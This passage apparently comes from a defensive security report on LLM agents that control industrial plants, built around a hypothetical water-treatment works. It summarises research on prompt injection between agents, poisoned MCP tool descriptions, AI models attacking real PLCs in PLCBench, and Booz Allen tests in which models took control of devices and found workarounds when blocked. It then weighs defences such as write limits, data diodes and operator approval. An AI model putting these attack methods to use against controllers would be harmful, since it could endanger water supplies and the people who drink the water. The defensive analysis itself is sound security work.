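| Abedini and colleagues, six agents | One agent | – | 65% at the centre, 24% at the edge | 33% |
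| Hagag and colleagues, web browsing | The user's request | 16% | 31% | 7% |
| Hagag and colleagues, writing code | The user's request | 43% | 18% | 21% |
| Hagag and colleagues, desktop tasks | The user's request | 16% | 9% | 14% |

Chains of agents are vulnerable when the attacker controls a channel, because every later agent depends on what came through it. The chain in He et al. had three agents, with the attacker just before the second, so the second and third agents both had to accept the false answer. In the chain model, a 93% success rate corresponds to about 96% acceptance at each step, far above the 50% in the example.

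Abedini and colleagues found that moving the attacker from the edge of a hub to the centre nearly tripled the success rate, averaged over six families of models. In the simplest connected version of the water works, the control agent is at the centre and outside text enters at the edge. This is safer for the owner, who would lose that advantage if someone let the control agent read supplier documents itself.

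Hagag and colleagues found no shape that was safest for every task. The hub was least safe for web browsing, probably because the central agent split a harmful job into single clicks and form entries that looked harmless to the agents carrying them out. The chain was least safe for coding, where its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the program in the usual order, which may have made a harmful request look like an ordinary specification. The desktop results are too close to rank the shapes, since the difference between 9% and 16% is only three of the 44 tasks.

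In some of these tests, the choice of model mattered more than how the agents were arranged. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browsing tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks, no matter how the researchers divided the roles. But these requests were openly harmful, and a model that refuses them may still accept a plausible false claim from another agent.

Networks with different shapes can also differ in how the group reaches a decision. In the five-agent networks of *Corrupting Ties* (2026), fully connected groups vote, while hubs and chains leave the final decision to one agent. A fully connected group may therefore do better because of the vote rather than the extra links. The water works would not gain that benefit by connecting all four agents, because the control agent would still decide alone.

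He and colleagues also tried to make the group answer that it could not help. This worked in 89% to 96% of the biology tests, with little difference between the shapes. They call this denial of service, but the attacker altered messages rather than delaying or blocking them. Signatures should therefore stop it, and the result is weak evidence of how agents cope when messages are late or missing.

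They also attacked two existing systems for writing software. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain, the attack succeeded 76% to 100% of the time. In ChatDev, it succeeded 45% to 69% of the time through the two agents involved in coding, but never through the two managerial agents they targeted. He and colleagues attribute the failures to ChatDev's rules, which fix the goal and output format of each phase of work. The control agent might gain similar protection if it accepted only a few fixed kinds of request, although a request in the right form can still contain a false number.

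None of these experiments on messages used industrial agents. One version of Shrestha and colleagues' simulated factory had five agents, but the attacks targeted its sensor readings. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes research on the risks of interaction between agents as still largely exploratory. The percentages above are therefore poor predictions for a plant, though the reasons some attacks succeeded and others failed are more likely to apply there.

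### Whether agents protect one another

Several of these results support the claim that adding agents makes a system safer because they catch one another's mistakes. In He and colleagues' mesh, the honest agents could challenge a changed answer, and the attack succeeded less than half as often as in the chain. Hagag and colleagues' browsing mesh completed 7% of harmful tasks, compared with 10% for a single agent. It also completed fewer legitimate tasks, 81% compared with 93%.

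The protection largely disappeared in He and colleagues' programming tests, where the attacker wanted the group to add a harmful function to an otherwise correct program. The AutoGen mesh added it in 92% to 96% of cases, almost as often as the chain, because the extra function did not stop the program from working and so gave the other agents no reason to object. A higher set-point with a plausible explanation is more like that extra function than like a wrong answer to a biology question.

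The attack's success also depended on when the targeted agent spoke. The agents in the mesh spoke in a fixed order, and the attack on the biology questions succeeded 44% of the time when it targeted the second of three agents and 95% when it targeted the last. No other agent could correct the last agent after it had spoken.

At the water works, checking is most likely to help if the checking agent has its own evidence. The monitoring agent, for example, could check a false report about the chlorine sensor against the dose and flow recorded in the historian. Its objection would have to reach the control agent before the set-point changed, and the control agent would have to act on it. In Triedman and colleagues' experiments, an agent sometimes recognised the danger, but nothing made the others wait for its warning.

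## Controllers and the gateways that lead to them

After the control agent at the water works accepts a proposal, sound or not, it still has to change a number in the controller by sending a request through the gateway. The gateway's design largely determines which machines an agent can affect, and therefore how much an attacker gains by misleading that agent.

### One tool call from agent to machine

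In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) built a complete path of this kind in a simulation of a small demonstration factory that assembles wooden blocks on plates. Six modules around a hexagonal conveyor belt dispense plates, add blocks, inspect the result, recycle rejects and deliver finished products. The factory is "skill-based", meaning each module offers a few named operations, such as Inspect, and hides the details of its motors and sensors.

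The gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for offering tools to language models. A program called an MCP server sends the agent a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which specifies the arguments it takes. An inspection then goes through five steps:

1. The inspection module's agent writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and any arguments.
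2. The agent's software passes the call to the module's MCP server.
3. The MCP server looks up the matching OPC UA method (an operation that the machine offers over the OPC UA standard) and calls it at the module's network address.
4. The module carries out the inspection. In a real factory, its controller would operate the sensors and motors at this point.
5. The result returns to the agent as text, and the model chooses its next step.

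Only the MCP server stores the module's address and the exact form of its methods. Engineers can therefore replace a machine and update only its gateway, while the agent keeps using names, descriptions and schemas.

The path at the water works ends in Modbus instead. Suppose the controller keeps its set-point in a register, in hundredths of a milligram per litre. When the control agent calls a tool with the value 1.4, the gateway multiplies it by 100 and writes 140 to that register. On its next cycle, the controller compares a reading of 1.0 with the target of 1.4 and speeds up the pump. The Modbus message doesn't mention the supplier's bulletin that led the agent to change the set-point, so no device after the gateway can check why it changed.

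Agents also depend on what the gateway reports back. In one of Köhle and colleagues' nine production tasks, a conveyor section falsely reported that it had moved a plate. Agents under a central coordinator worked around the fault in all ten runs. Agents that dealt with one another directly succeeded in five, and a single agent in charge of the whole factory succeeded in four. The test simulated a broken machine, but a compromised gateway could send the same false report. Separate software also added a running record of the factory's state to every prompt. Without that record, the single agent succeeded in two runs instead of four, although with ten runs each the difference could be chance.

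### What a gateway holds

An OPC UA server can require a certificate and a login, which a plain Modbus device cannot. The gateway holds these credentials, so the agent doesn't need them. Anyone who takes over the gateway gets the credentials, and anyone who misleads the agent can use them without seeing them. Modbus has no credentials to steal, but the gateway gives the agent a permitted route through the firewall to a device that doesn't verify who is sending commands.

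A gateway that serves many devices concentrates this access. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes laboratory tests by Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, in which AI models acted as attackers. The models found a single SCADA gateway with live, logged-in sessions to 14 devices, including every PLC they had identified. The gateway was ordinary supervisory software with no connection to agents, but an MCP server that connects agents to a whole plant would concentrate access in much the same way.

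*IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP gateways for ten industrial protocols and describes their limitations. Every tool call runs with the gateway's own privileges, whoever made it, and the gateways keep no tamper-evident log of the calls. Suppose the owner of the water works installed such a gateway and connected the monitoring agent to it as well, to read live values. The monitoring agent could then also change the set-point, and nobody could prove which agent had done it. The owner could avoid this by giving the monitoring agent a second copy of the gateway with writing switched off.

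Köhle and colleagues' system allows a comparison of several arrangements, although they chose them to study performance and did no security tests.

| Arrangement | What an intruder in one gateway reaches | What one misled agent reaches |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway for each module, agents deal with one another directly | One module and its stretch of belt | The same, plus whatever it can persuade other agents to do |
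| A gateway for each module, one agent coordinates | One module, or the belt | For the coordinator, the belt directly and every module by request |
| One gateway and one agent for everything | The whole factory | The whole factory |
| Agents write a program, which an engineer reviews before use | No live machine | Whatever the engineer fails to notice |

The two right-hand columns are inferences from the layout. Separate gateways protect one another only if an intruder cannot take over the computer that runs them all.

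When access was split among agents with separate gateways that dealt with one another directly, they completed 93% of orders on average, the same as the single agent, but took 353 seconds rather than 163. The coordinated version completed 87%. Köhle and colleagues suggest the last arrangement as future work. It would remove the language model from live operation, but the system would no longer be able to respond to faults as they occur, which was one reason for using agents.

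The system also has a shared broker that passes messages between programs using the MQTT protocol. It carries the agents' messages and the events that update the record of the factory's state and the lists of tools each agent may currently use. An intruder who could publish false messages on this broker might mislead all the agents about where the plates are without accessing a gateway.

### Altered tool descriptions

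The agent's only information about a tool is its name, description and schema, so someone who changes the description also changes the agent's prediction of what the machine will do. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.

The altered text can state a false fact. Suppose the description of the set-point tool at the water works gives the unit as milligrams per litre, and an attacker changes this to tenths of a milligram per litre. An agent aiming for 1.0 mg per litre will now send 10. The gateway still treats the number as milligrams per litre, so it will write 1,000 to the register, a target of 10 mg per litre. This happens even though the agent's reasoning is correct and the readings and the operator's goal are genuine.

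A tool description can also contain an instruction, for example to call some other tool first. This form of prompt injection is particularly useful to an attacker because an agent reads its tool descriptions in every task, whereas the maintenance agent reads a hostile bulletin only when it opens it. Models may also be more likely to follow instructions in tool descriptions. In the experiment by Watson and colleagues on specification sheets, instructions placed in the prompt worked more often than those inside a document. They did not test tool descriptions, and neither did Köhle and colleagues or Xavier and colleagues, so it is unknown how often this would work against an industrial agent.

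To change a tool's description, an outsider would usually need access to the gateway's files or influence over the supplier that writes and updates the gateway. Reviewing the descriptions at installation is not enough, because an MCP server can send different ones later. Ordinary software can compare each description with an approved copy and refuse any that differ. This would work even in Köhle and colleagues' factory, where the list of tools changes constantly, because their software only hides tools that don't apply at the moment and leaves the other descriptions unchanged. Signing the descriptions gives weaker protection, since a supplier's compromised server could sign a false one.

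Numeric limits are a second line of defence. A gateway that refuses any set-point above 1.5 would reject the set-point of 10 regardless of the description.

### What 2,820 tool calls tested

Xavier and colleagues tested three of their ten gateways (Modbus, OPC UA and MQTT) in 870 runs with a total of 2,820 tool calls.

| Part of the test | Runs | What the gateways had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
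| Normal use | 480 | 16 tasks, such as writing a value and reading it back | All succeeded |
| Bad requests | 210 | Reject seven kinds of error, such as an address that does not exist | A clear error every time |
| Stress | 120 | Handle simultaneous requests, 50 reads in a row, or a device restart | MQTT gateway failed to reconnect within a second of a restart |
| Recovery | 60 | Reconnect after a restart, with a longer wait | All three reconnected |

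These results show good reliability, but they are not evidence about security, because nobody attacked the gateways. The researchers scripted every call instead of using a language model, so that they could measure the gateways without a model's variability, and they sent the calls to a simulated device on the same computer. The calls were also less varied than the total suggests, since 1,500 of the 2,820 came from three stress tasks with 50 reads each, repeated ten times.

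Two of the features they tested have some bearing on security. With writing switched off, the Modbus gateway refused all 30 write attempts. It also rejected the value 70,000, because a Modbus register cannot hold more than 65,535. At the water works, a register value of 65,535 would mean 655 mg of chlorine per litre, so this check would allow every harmful dose the register can hold. Somebody who knows the process has to set a useful limit, and even a sensible limit would not stop an attacker who asks for 1.4 mg per litre.

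The gateways also return the type of error the agent made, so that it can correct the request. This feedback is just as helpful to an agent that is following an injected instruction. Outside attackers get much less guidance from a controller, and tests on real controllers show how much this hinders them.

### From reaching a controller to lasting physical effect

An attacker may reach a controller but be unable to write to it, or may write to it without meaningfully affecting the plant. At the water works, the attacker could write a value to a register that has no role in dosing, or the controller's program could overwrite the value on the next cycle. The chlorine level could also rise for a few seconds and then fall back. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured these stages of an attack separately in *PLCBench*.

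The researchers used four commercial controllers: a Siemens S7-300, a Schneider M241, a Beckhoff CX2030 and a Mitsubishi R08CPU. Each uses a different protocol; the Schneider uses Modbus. They connected each controller to four simulated processes: a water tank, a heater, a tank with heating, and four linked tanks. The simulation supplied sensor values, the real controller ran its program on them and returned commands, and the simulation calculated what the process did next. Five language models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT 5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Sonnet 5) then tried to push each process into a harmful state and keep it there for 30 seconds. The researchers ran each combination of controller, process and model three times, for a total of 240 episodes, each limited to 100 actions and one hour.

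The agents played outsiders who had already gained access to the network. They received the controller's address, a description of the process, the harmful goal, a limited view of the process and ordinary programming tools. They had to work out which protocol the controller used, what its memory cells meant and what its program did. Zhou and colleagues scored the episodes from recorded traffic and process data rather than from the agents' claims. They had also run every process for an hour without an agent to make sure that none entered even the warning state by itself.

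| Stage | Episodes that reached it | Episodes that got no further |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 240 | 49 |
| Found the controller's service | 191 | 49 |
| Read valid data | 142 | 1 |
| Wrote any value | 141 | 4 |
| Wrote a value that the process uses | 137 | 22 |
| Held a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 | 40 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | – |

Of the 240 episodes, 98 ended before a valid read, five stopped between a valid read and a relevant write, 62 included a relevant write without the lasting effect, and 75 (31.3%) succeeded. The most worrying result in the table is that 137 of the 142 agents that could read a controller could also change something the process used. Zhou and colleagues left the controllers writable on purpose, but many plant operators leave theirs writable without considering it.

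The overall success rate of 31.3% is an average across five models, but an attacker would choose the best one. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of 48 episodes, while the other four models each succeeded in between 5 and 15. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with all 16 combinations of controller and process, but in all three repetitions with only 9 of them. An attacker who can retry would care more about whether the model can succeed at least once than whether it succeeds every time.

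Success also depended heavily on the controller. All 60 episodes on the Siemens controller produced a valid read, as did 58 of 60 on the Schneider. On the Beckhoff, agents found the service in every episode but got data from it in only 12. On the Mitsubishi, they found the service in only 12 episodes, and read data in all of those. Only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read data from either of the last two controllers. Zhou and colleagues regard unfamiliar protocols as an obstacle that will gradually disappear as models improve, and advise owners not to count them as protection. The water works uses Modbus, so it does not have an unfamiliar protocol to rely on in any case.

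Once an agent had made a relevant write, the difficulty was controlling the process. Many agents moved it but then failed to hold it in the harmful state. They sustained that state in 25 of 34 such episodes with the single tank, but in only 11 of 33 with the four linked tanks, where they had to keep one tank high while holding another in a narrow range.

Agents succeeded more often when the researchers gave them extra process data, including intermediate physical values, the state of the control loop and summaries of recent readings. In 90 matched pairs of episodes on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, the extra data raised the success rate after a relevant write from 44.2% (38 of 86 episodes) to 64.0% (57 of 89). Agents obtained a valid read in all 90 episodes with or without it. The comparison left out the single tank and the two difficult controllers, so the size of the gain may not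 apply to them.

That extra data is roughly what a historian contains. A read-only agent that leaks historian records cannot move a valve, but it could give someone who already has write access what they need to hold the process in a harmful state. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping detailed monitoring data separate from write access, but connecting the monitoring agent to the control agent combines them.

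### What this implies for a plant's own agent

Zhou and colleagues did not test an agent that belongs to the plant, so any conclusion about one is an inference from their results. Such an agent starts with most of what the outsiders lacked: a working gateway, any credentials the controller requires, and a list of tags identifying each value. The 98 episodes that ended before a valid read would presumably have got further with those advantages.

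Some of the results support this. When the researchers replaced the four real controllers with a software controller that always used Modbus, the agents made a relevant write in all 60 episodes, compared with 57% on the real controllers, and succeeded in 30. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of the 40 episodes in which it made a relevant write. In eight of its ten failures, it never made one. The researchers also wrote a script that included each controller's memory map. It produced the lasting harmful effect in all 16 combinations, because the study included only combinations in which it did.

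If all 240 episodes had reached a relevant write and then succeeded at the observed rate of 75 in 137, there would have been roughly 131 successes instead of 75. This estimate might well be too high, because the strongest model raises the observed rate. The other four models succeeded in 37 of the 97 episodes in which they reached a relevant write.

There are two reasons to expect a misled control agent to succeed less often than the agents in PLCBench. First, the PLCBench agents were given a harmful goal at the start, whereas somebody has to mislead the control agent. If a false proposal persuades it 20% of the time and the attempt then works 55% of the time, the combined chance is 11%. Second, the control agent's tools are narrower. PLCBench agents could send a controller any read or write request its protocol allowed, while the gateway at the water works can offer just one tool that changes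 one set-point.

Changing a set-point may take less skill than anything the PLCBench agents attempted, because the controller moves the process to the new target and holds it there for as long as the target remains. An agent that has been told the correct chlorine level is 1.4 can enter that value as the set-point without having to override the control loop.

### Booz Allen's tests and the attacks under way

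Booz Allen's tests, published on 6 October 2026, began further from the machinery. Its laboratory in Virginia imitates a manufacturing plant divided into zones, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a SCADA system and a robotic arm. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the firm used two leading models that it declined to name. The models knew the network boundaries and had general directions, but no technical documents. They achieved all eight goals the firm set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

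The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. Help Net Security says a skilled engineer could make the same moves, but that a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days. The models had to stop for human approval before exploiting a weakness or causing a physical effect.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results, because it advertises services for protecting industrial plants (*OT Cybersecurity for Business*) and sells products for defending against AI attackers (Help Net Security, *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure*, 2026). The published accounts also do not give the number of attempts, so eight goals out of eight is not a success rate and cannot be compared with the 31.3% in PLCBench. Booz Allen's tests do cover the route from the edge of the plant's network to the controller,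 which PLCBench left out. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models on long simulated attacks that include industrial scenarios, but Zhou and colleagues note that such tests score progress through the network rather than lasting physical effects.

Real attackers have started to use AI for the same purpose. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which NSA (2026) announced on 19 August, reports that attackers are searching for internet-exposed Siemens controllers and using AI to write scripts that exploit them. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program. The targets include the S7-300, which yielded valid data in every PLCBench episode. The five US agencies judge that the attackers are probably still doing reconnaissance and developing their tools to prepare for later disruption. The advisory does not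 report any physical damage from these scripts.

Help Net Security recounts an earlier case in which the industrial security company Dragos found that an intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector management interface as a possible route to operational technology. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got into the control systems. Attackers have disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states over six months and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

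None of these attackers came in through a plant's own agents. According to the Siemens advisory, they disguise their scripts as legitimate monitoring tools, and the agencies advise plants to watch for automated scripts that communicate with controllers, especially at odd hours. The advisory does not discuss agents, but an agent's gateway is such a script and may run at any hour. This suggests that an owner who installs agents will have to exempt the gateway from the alarms, which will make an intruder who controls it, or imitates it well, harder to notice.

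### What interlocks and safety systems still prevent

Even a successful write is subject to the plant's protective interlocks and trips. An interlock blocks an action unless a condition is met. For example, it may let a dosing pump run only while water is flowing. A trip forces the process into a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Some plants program these rules into the controller that runs the process, and others into a separate safety system.

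The controllers in PLCBench had protections of the first kind, and the agents succeeded despite them.

| Process | Harmful state | Protection in the controller's program | Successes after a relevant write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tank | Level above 85% | Forces the level down from 90% | 25 of 34 |
| Heater | Above 130°C | Forces cooling above 135°C | 20 of 36 |
| Tank with heating | Level above 85% and temperature above 60°C | At high level, changes inlet and drain but leaves the heater as it was | 19 of 34 |
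| Four linked tanks | Tank 3 above 85% while tank 4 is at 45–60% | Locks out when an upper tank exceeds 95% | 11 of 33 |

In each case, the protection did not fully cover the harmful state. The researchers chose both the harmful states and the protections, so the table does not show how common such gaps are. A competent engineer who believed that harm began at 130°C would not set the trip at 135°C, but harmful combinations are easier to overlook. A level of 86% and a temperature of 61°C may each be harmless alone but harmful together, and a trip that checks each measurement separately will never react to the combination. Zhou and colleagues' experiment also had no operators, who might have intervened in a real plant.

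A worse weakness of rules inside an ordinary controller is that anyone who can replace the program can delete them. IOActive's *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026) summarises a US government advisory about attackers who changed the control logic at a US site to disable the safety shutdown and the alarms, so that unsafe conditions could develop without warning. An agent with access to the engineering workstation could do the same, but the control agent at the water works cannot as long as its gateway offers only a tool for set-points.

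A separate safety system avoids the problem if the agents and their gateways have no path to it, but it is a computer and can still be attacked. The Siemens models that attackers are now probing include the F-series safety controllers, and the 2017 Triton malware specifically targeted a plant's safety controllers. Zhou and colleagues advise against safety mechanisms that depend on values an attacker can change through the same interface as the process. If an owner lets an agent read the safety system's data, the connection should carry data only out of that system.

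Simple safeguards can be effective. In one of Booz Allen's runs, a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely, and one controller at first rejected a stop command. But Help Net Security reports that the models often found another method when blocked.

A limit in the machinery itself is harder to get around. Suppose the dosing pump at the water works physically cannot deliver more than 20 grams of chlorine per hour. At a flow of 10 m³ per hour, the level can then never exceed

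20 g per hour ÷ 10 m³ per hour = 2 g per m³ = 2 mg per litre

whatever set-point an agent writes and whatever the sensor reads. At night, if the flow drops to 4 m³ per hour, the same pump could reach 5 mg per litre. The owner would need a smaller pump, or an independent device that measures the chlorine and cuts the pump's power when there is too much.

Upper limits would not stop an attacker who lowers the chlorine set-point to 0.1. The pump would slow down and under-treated water would leave the works. Stopping the pump, which is the safe response to too much chlorine, would make this worse. The works therefore needs a low-chlorine alarm with its own sensor, and either a valve that shuts off the supply or an alert operator to respond.

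## Which points are critical and what protects them

A small water works cannot protect every exposure point equally well, because a second chlorine sensor, an alarm and a shut-off valve all cost money. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, a guide that five US departments and agencies published in April 2026, advises owners to map the routes an attacker could take and to rank the risks by likelihood and impact. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Mischa Beckett of GDIT, a US government contractor, suggests the quicker approach of starting with the systems where an unauthorised change could cause immediate physical harm.

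### Four questions about each point

Beckett's rule identifies the controller as critical, but it gives little help in comparing a sensor with a pump manual. Four questions make that comparison easier: how many paths to harm pass through the point, what authority it holds, how soon somebody would notice misuse, and whether the owner can reverse the effect.

The table gives the answers for the version of the water works in which all four agents message each other. That version has 16 paths, 15 through the agents and one directly from the sensors to the controller.

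| Point | Paths through it (of 16) | Authority | When misuse would show | How the owner reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field sensors | 6 | None, but the controller acts on their readings | At the next independent test of the water | Repair or recalibrate the sensor |
| Supplier documents | 5 | None | Perhaps only when an odd proposal appears | Delete the document, and any copies in tickets and memories |
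| Channel from maintenance agent to control agent | 5 | Whatever the control agent can be talked into | At once, if somebody reads the messages | Discard the message, if the control agent has not yet acted |
| Control agent | 15 | The chlorine set-point | When somebody compares the set-point with the intended one | Restore the old set-point |
| Gateway | 15 | Every value it can write | In the historian, although the gateway can send the agent a false confirmation | Replace its software and credentials |
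| Controller | 16 | The pump's full range | Possibly late, if the intruder also changed the alarms | Reload the program from a clean backup |

An owner who looks only at the number of paths can overestimate how much removing an agent helps. The maintenance agent lies on 11 of the 15 agent paths, because the demand feed and the sensor data can also travel through it. Removing it leaves only 4 paths but shuts out only the supplier documents. The demand feed and the sensor data can still reach the controller.

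The control agent and the gateway lie on all 15 agent paths, so blocking either one stops every source. This is true however the owner connects the other agents, as long as only the control agent has write authority. The gateway is the better place for a check because it is ordinary software that can apply a fixed rule to a number, whereas the control agent is a language model that someone may persuade.

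An operator can restore a set-point in seconds but can't recover water that has already left the works. At 10 m³ per hour, a bad change reversed after 6 minutes affects 1 m³ of water, and one that lasts a day affects 240 m³. A tampered sensor is therefore more serious than you would expect from its 6 paths, because a false reading looks normal until somebody tests the water, while a changed set-point appears in the historian immediately. The false reading also goes straight from the sensor to the controller, without passing through the control agent or the gateway.

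### What each protection leaves open

| Protection | Automatic agent paths left (of 15) | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Messages only from the operations zone to the business zone | 1 | Repair proposals and demand forecasts for the control agent |
| Data diode leading out of the control zone | 0 | All set-point changes by agents |
| Gateway with writing switched off | 0 | All set-point changes by agents |
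| Limits on the set-point | 15, but only within the limits | Larger changes, including useful ones |
| Operator approval of each change | 0 | Speed, and the operator's time |
| Fallback to working without agents | 15 until somebody uses it | Time for practice and upkeep |

None of these protections changes the sensors' direct route to the controller, so the works needs an independent measurement of chlorine in any case.

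### Segmentation and one-way export

CISA's April guide calls segmentation one of the most effective controls in OT but warns that it "alone is not foolproof". Staff may misconfigure a virtual network or write a firewall rule that allows too much, and removable media can carry an attack across an air gap. The guide applies zero trust to plants. This approach assumes an attacker is already inside the network, so it keeps checking who or what is asking for access.

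Segmentation can extend to single values. The guide suggests read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller, so the gateway at the water works might be allowed to write the chlorine set-point and nothing else. A plain Modbus controller cannot enforce such a rule, so the owner would need a firewall in front of it that checks the function code and register number in each Modbus message. The firewall would restrict an intruder who has taken over the gateway, but it would not stop a misled control agent, because the agent's only tool writes to the permitted register.

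An intruder already inside the control zone could also send Modbus messages straight to the controller, whether or not the plant uses agents. For old protocols, the guide recommends a secure tunnel between two devices that prove their identity. This requires no change to the controller. The guide generally considers signatures safer than full encryption for OT.

One-way export removes the agents' route to the controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant pushes out only the data or summaries an AI system needs, through an audited buffer to the business network. If a data diode guarded the control zone, the control agent could still calculate a set-point, but a person would have to enter it. The exported data could still help an attacker, since attacks in PLCBench succeeded more often with extra process data. Hourly averages would reveal less than the full record, but they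 would also hide short faults from the monitoring agent.

Isolation also has drawbacks during an attack. CISA warns that abruptly cutting a plant's connections can disrupt critical processes and even cause a safety incident, and it wants security staff to agree with operators beforehand which functions can continue and for how long. It also advises owners to design each zone to run by itself. The chlorine loop can do so today because it doesn't depend on the agents. It might not be able to in a few years if operators come to rely on the control agent to adjust the set-point after heavy rain and no longer remember to do it themselves.

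### Read-only access

Disabling writes at the gateway costs almost nothing and removes all 15 automatic paths. Something other than the agent has to enforce this restriction, because injected text can override a prompt instruction that forbids set-point changes. A firewall rule that lets the agent's computer connect to the controller also lets it write, because Modbus reads and writes use the same connection and differ only in their function codes.

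The Modbus gateway in *IndustriConnect* refused every test write when writing was turned off. But anyone who controls the gateway's settings can turn writing back on. A separate firewall that blocks the write codes would still stop those writes, so the owner should probably have both.

Write access can also be temporary. CISA recommends "just-in-time" access, which grants powerful permissions only when needed and for a limited period, and notes that operators often use it to confine suppliers' remote connections to maintenance windows. The owner of the water works could let the gateway write for only half an hour a day, while an operator watches. An intruder who had taken over the gateway would then be unable to write for 98% of the day. The limit would protect much less against a false claim in a bulletin or a maintenance ticket, because the claim can stay there until the window opens.

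### Limits enforced outside the agent

CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to set safe operating bounds and to return to non-AI systems when an AI system's output falls below performance or safety thresholds. At the water works, the gateway could reject any set-point below 0.5 or above 1.5 mg per litre. It would reject requests for 10 or 0.1 but accept 1.4. A second rule might limit the total change to 0.1 mg per litre per day. Moving the set-point from 1.0 to 1.4 would then take four days, giving operators several chances to ask why it is rising.

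These rules limit the set-point rather than the water. If the controller is working properly,

chlorine in the water = set-point − sensor error

where the error is positive when the sensor reads too high. Suppose an attacker can mislead the control agent and also shift the sensor by 0.4 in either direction. The highest level is then 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, and the lowest is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, exactly the under-treated water that the lower limit was meant to prevent.

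The best place for the limits is the controller's own program. An intruder who takes over the gateway, or sends Modbus messages around it, can then only set values within the allowed range. To remove the limits, the intruder would need access to the engineering workstation. Adding the limits takes a few lines of code, but someone who understands the process has to choose the numbers.

A narrow range will sometimes block a change the plant needs. After contamination upstream, for example, the operator may want 1.8. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests documented procedures and, where necessary, short-lived, closely audited emergency accounts. The agents should not have access to these accounts, because an attacker could then write a false report of contamination to get the control agent to lift the limit.

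### Human approval

Having an operator approve each set-point change puts a person in every path that would otherwise be automatic. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest handling AI recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. They urge more caution with systems that influence control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

The full process in the April guide has engineering, safety, operations and maintenance reviews before formal authorisation. That suits a new controller program but is far too slow for a set-point that needs to change within hours, so in practice one operator will probably approve most of the control agent's proposals.

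If the operator sees only the historian, they rely on the same falsified chlorine value of 0.6 as the agent, and a set-point of 1.4 will look sensible. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. A handheld test would show chlorine at 1.0, and the operator would refuse the change. The test takes a few minutes each time and requires somebody on site, which a small works may not have at night.

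The operator's attention is also limited. Suppose the control agent makes 20 proposals a day and one in every 1,000 is harmful. The operator will see a harmful one about every 50 days, after approving hundreds of sound ones, and may by then have stopped reading proposals carefully. The owner could let changes of less than 0.05 go through automatically, up to a daily total, and require approval for the rest. The operator would have fewer proposals to read, but a patient attacker could do harm gradually through the small changes.

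CISA and ASD's ACSC also suggest that operators ask AI systems to document how they reached their decisions, although the agencies consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for OT. Even a good explanation would not expose false data, because the control agent would correctly explain that the record shows 0.6 and the target is 1.0. The operator would learn more from a list of each fact's source, especially if it showed that a proposed change rested entirely on one supplier's bulletin.

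Approval also depends on the gateway. If the gateway accepts requests that nobody has approved, the approval screen cannot stop them. The gateway should also check that the value it is about to write is the one the operator saw.

### Working without the agents, and without the controller

CISA and ASD's ACSC want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to traditional automation or manual operation. These two fallbacks differ greatly in difficulty.

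At the water works, an operator can easily go back to traditional automation by disconnecting the gateway. The controller keeps running, but it also keeps the last set-point it received. If the control agent wrote 1.4 before the gateway was disconnected, the controller will go on holding the water at 1.4. The operator therefore also has to restore a known good set-point from a record that the agents cannot edit.

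Software could disconnect the agents automatically, since the process does not depend on them from minute to minute. Automatic action on the process itself is riskier. Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate, also quoted by MeriTalk, warns that the automated responses common in office computing could interrupt the clean water supply.

If an intruder has replaced the controller's program, there is no trustworthy automation to go back to, and the operator has to run the pump by hand. For a target of 1.0 mg per litre, the pump should add 10 grams per hour by day but only 4 at night, if the flow falls to 4 m³ per hour. An operator who leaves the pump at 10 grams overnight will get

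10 g per hour ÷ 4 m³ per hour = 2.5 mg per litre

Somebody must therefore stay at the works day and night to test the water and adjust the pump. A small works may not have enough staff to keep this up for more than a day or two.

Plants can probably run without their agents, since most did until recently. Manual operation is a much less effective response to a compromised controller, and it could become even less effective if agents take over more of the work. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode the manual skills staff need when the AI fails.

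Faster recovery shortens the time that staff must run equipment by hand. An owner who can reload a clean controller program in four hours has to run the pump manually only for that long. CISA's guide recommends keeping backups of the program, its list of inputs and outputs and its start-up values, and keeping licensed engineering software on site. It also suggests standby systems that staff can swap in quickly. Beckett recommends hour-long exercises in which staff talk through an attack, which she calls very cheap and valuable as a first step. Such an exercise would show whether anyone knows where the backup is, but it would not teach a new operator to dose chlorine by hand.

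### What governments ask of plant owners

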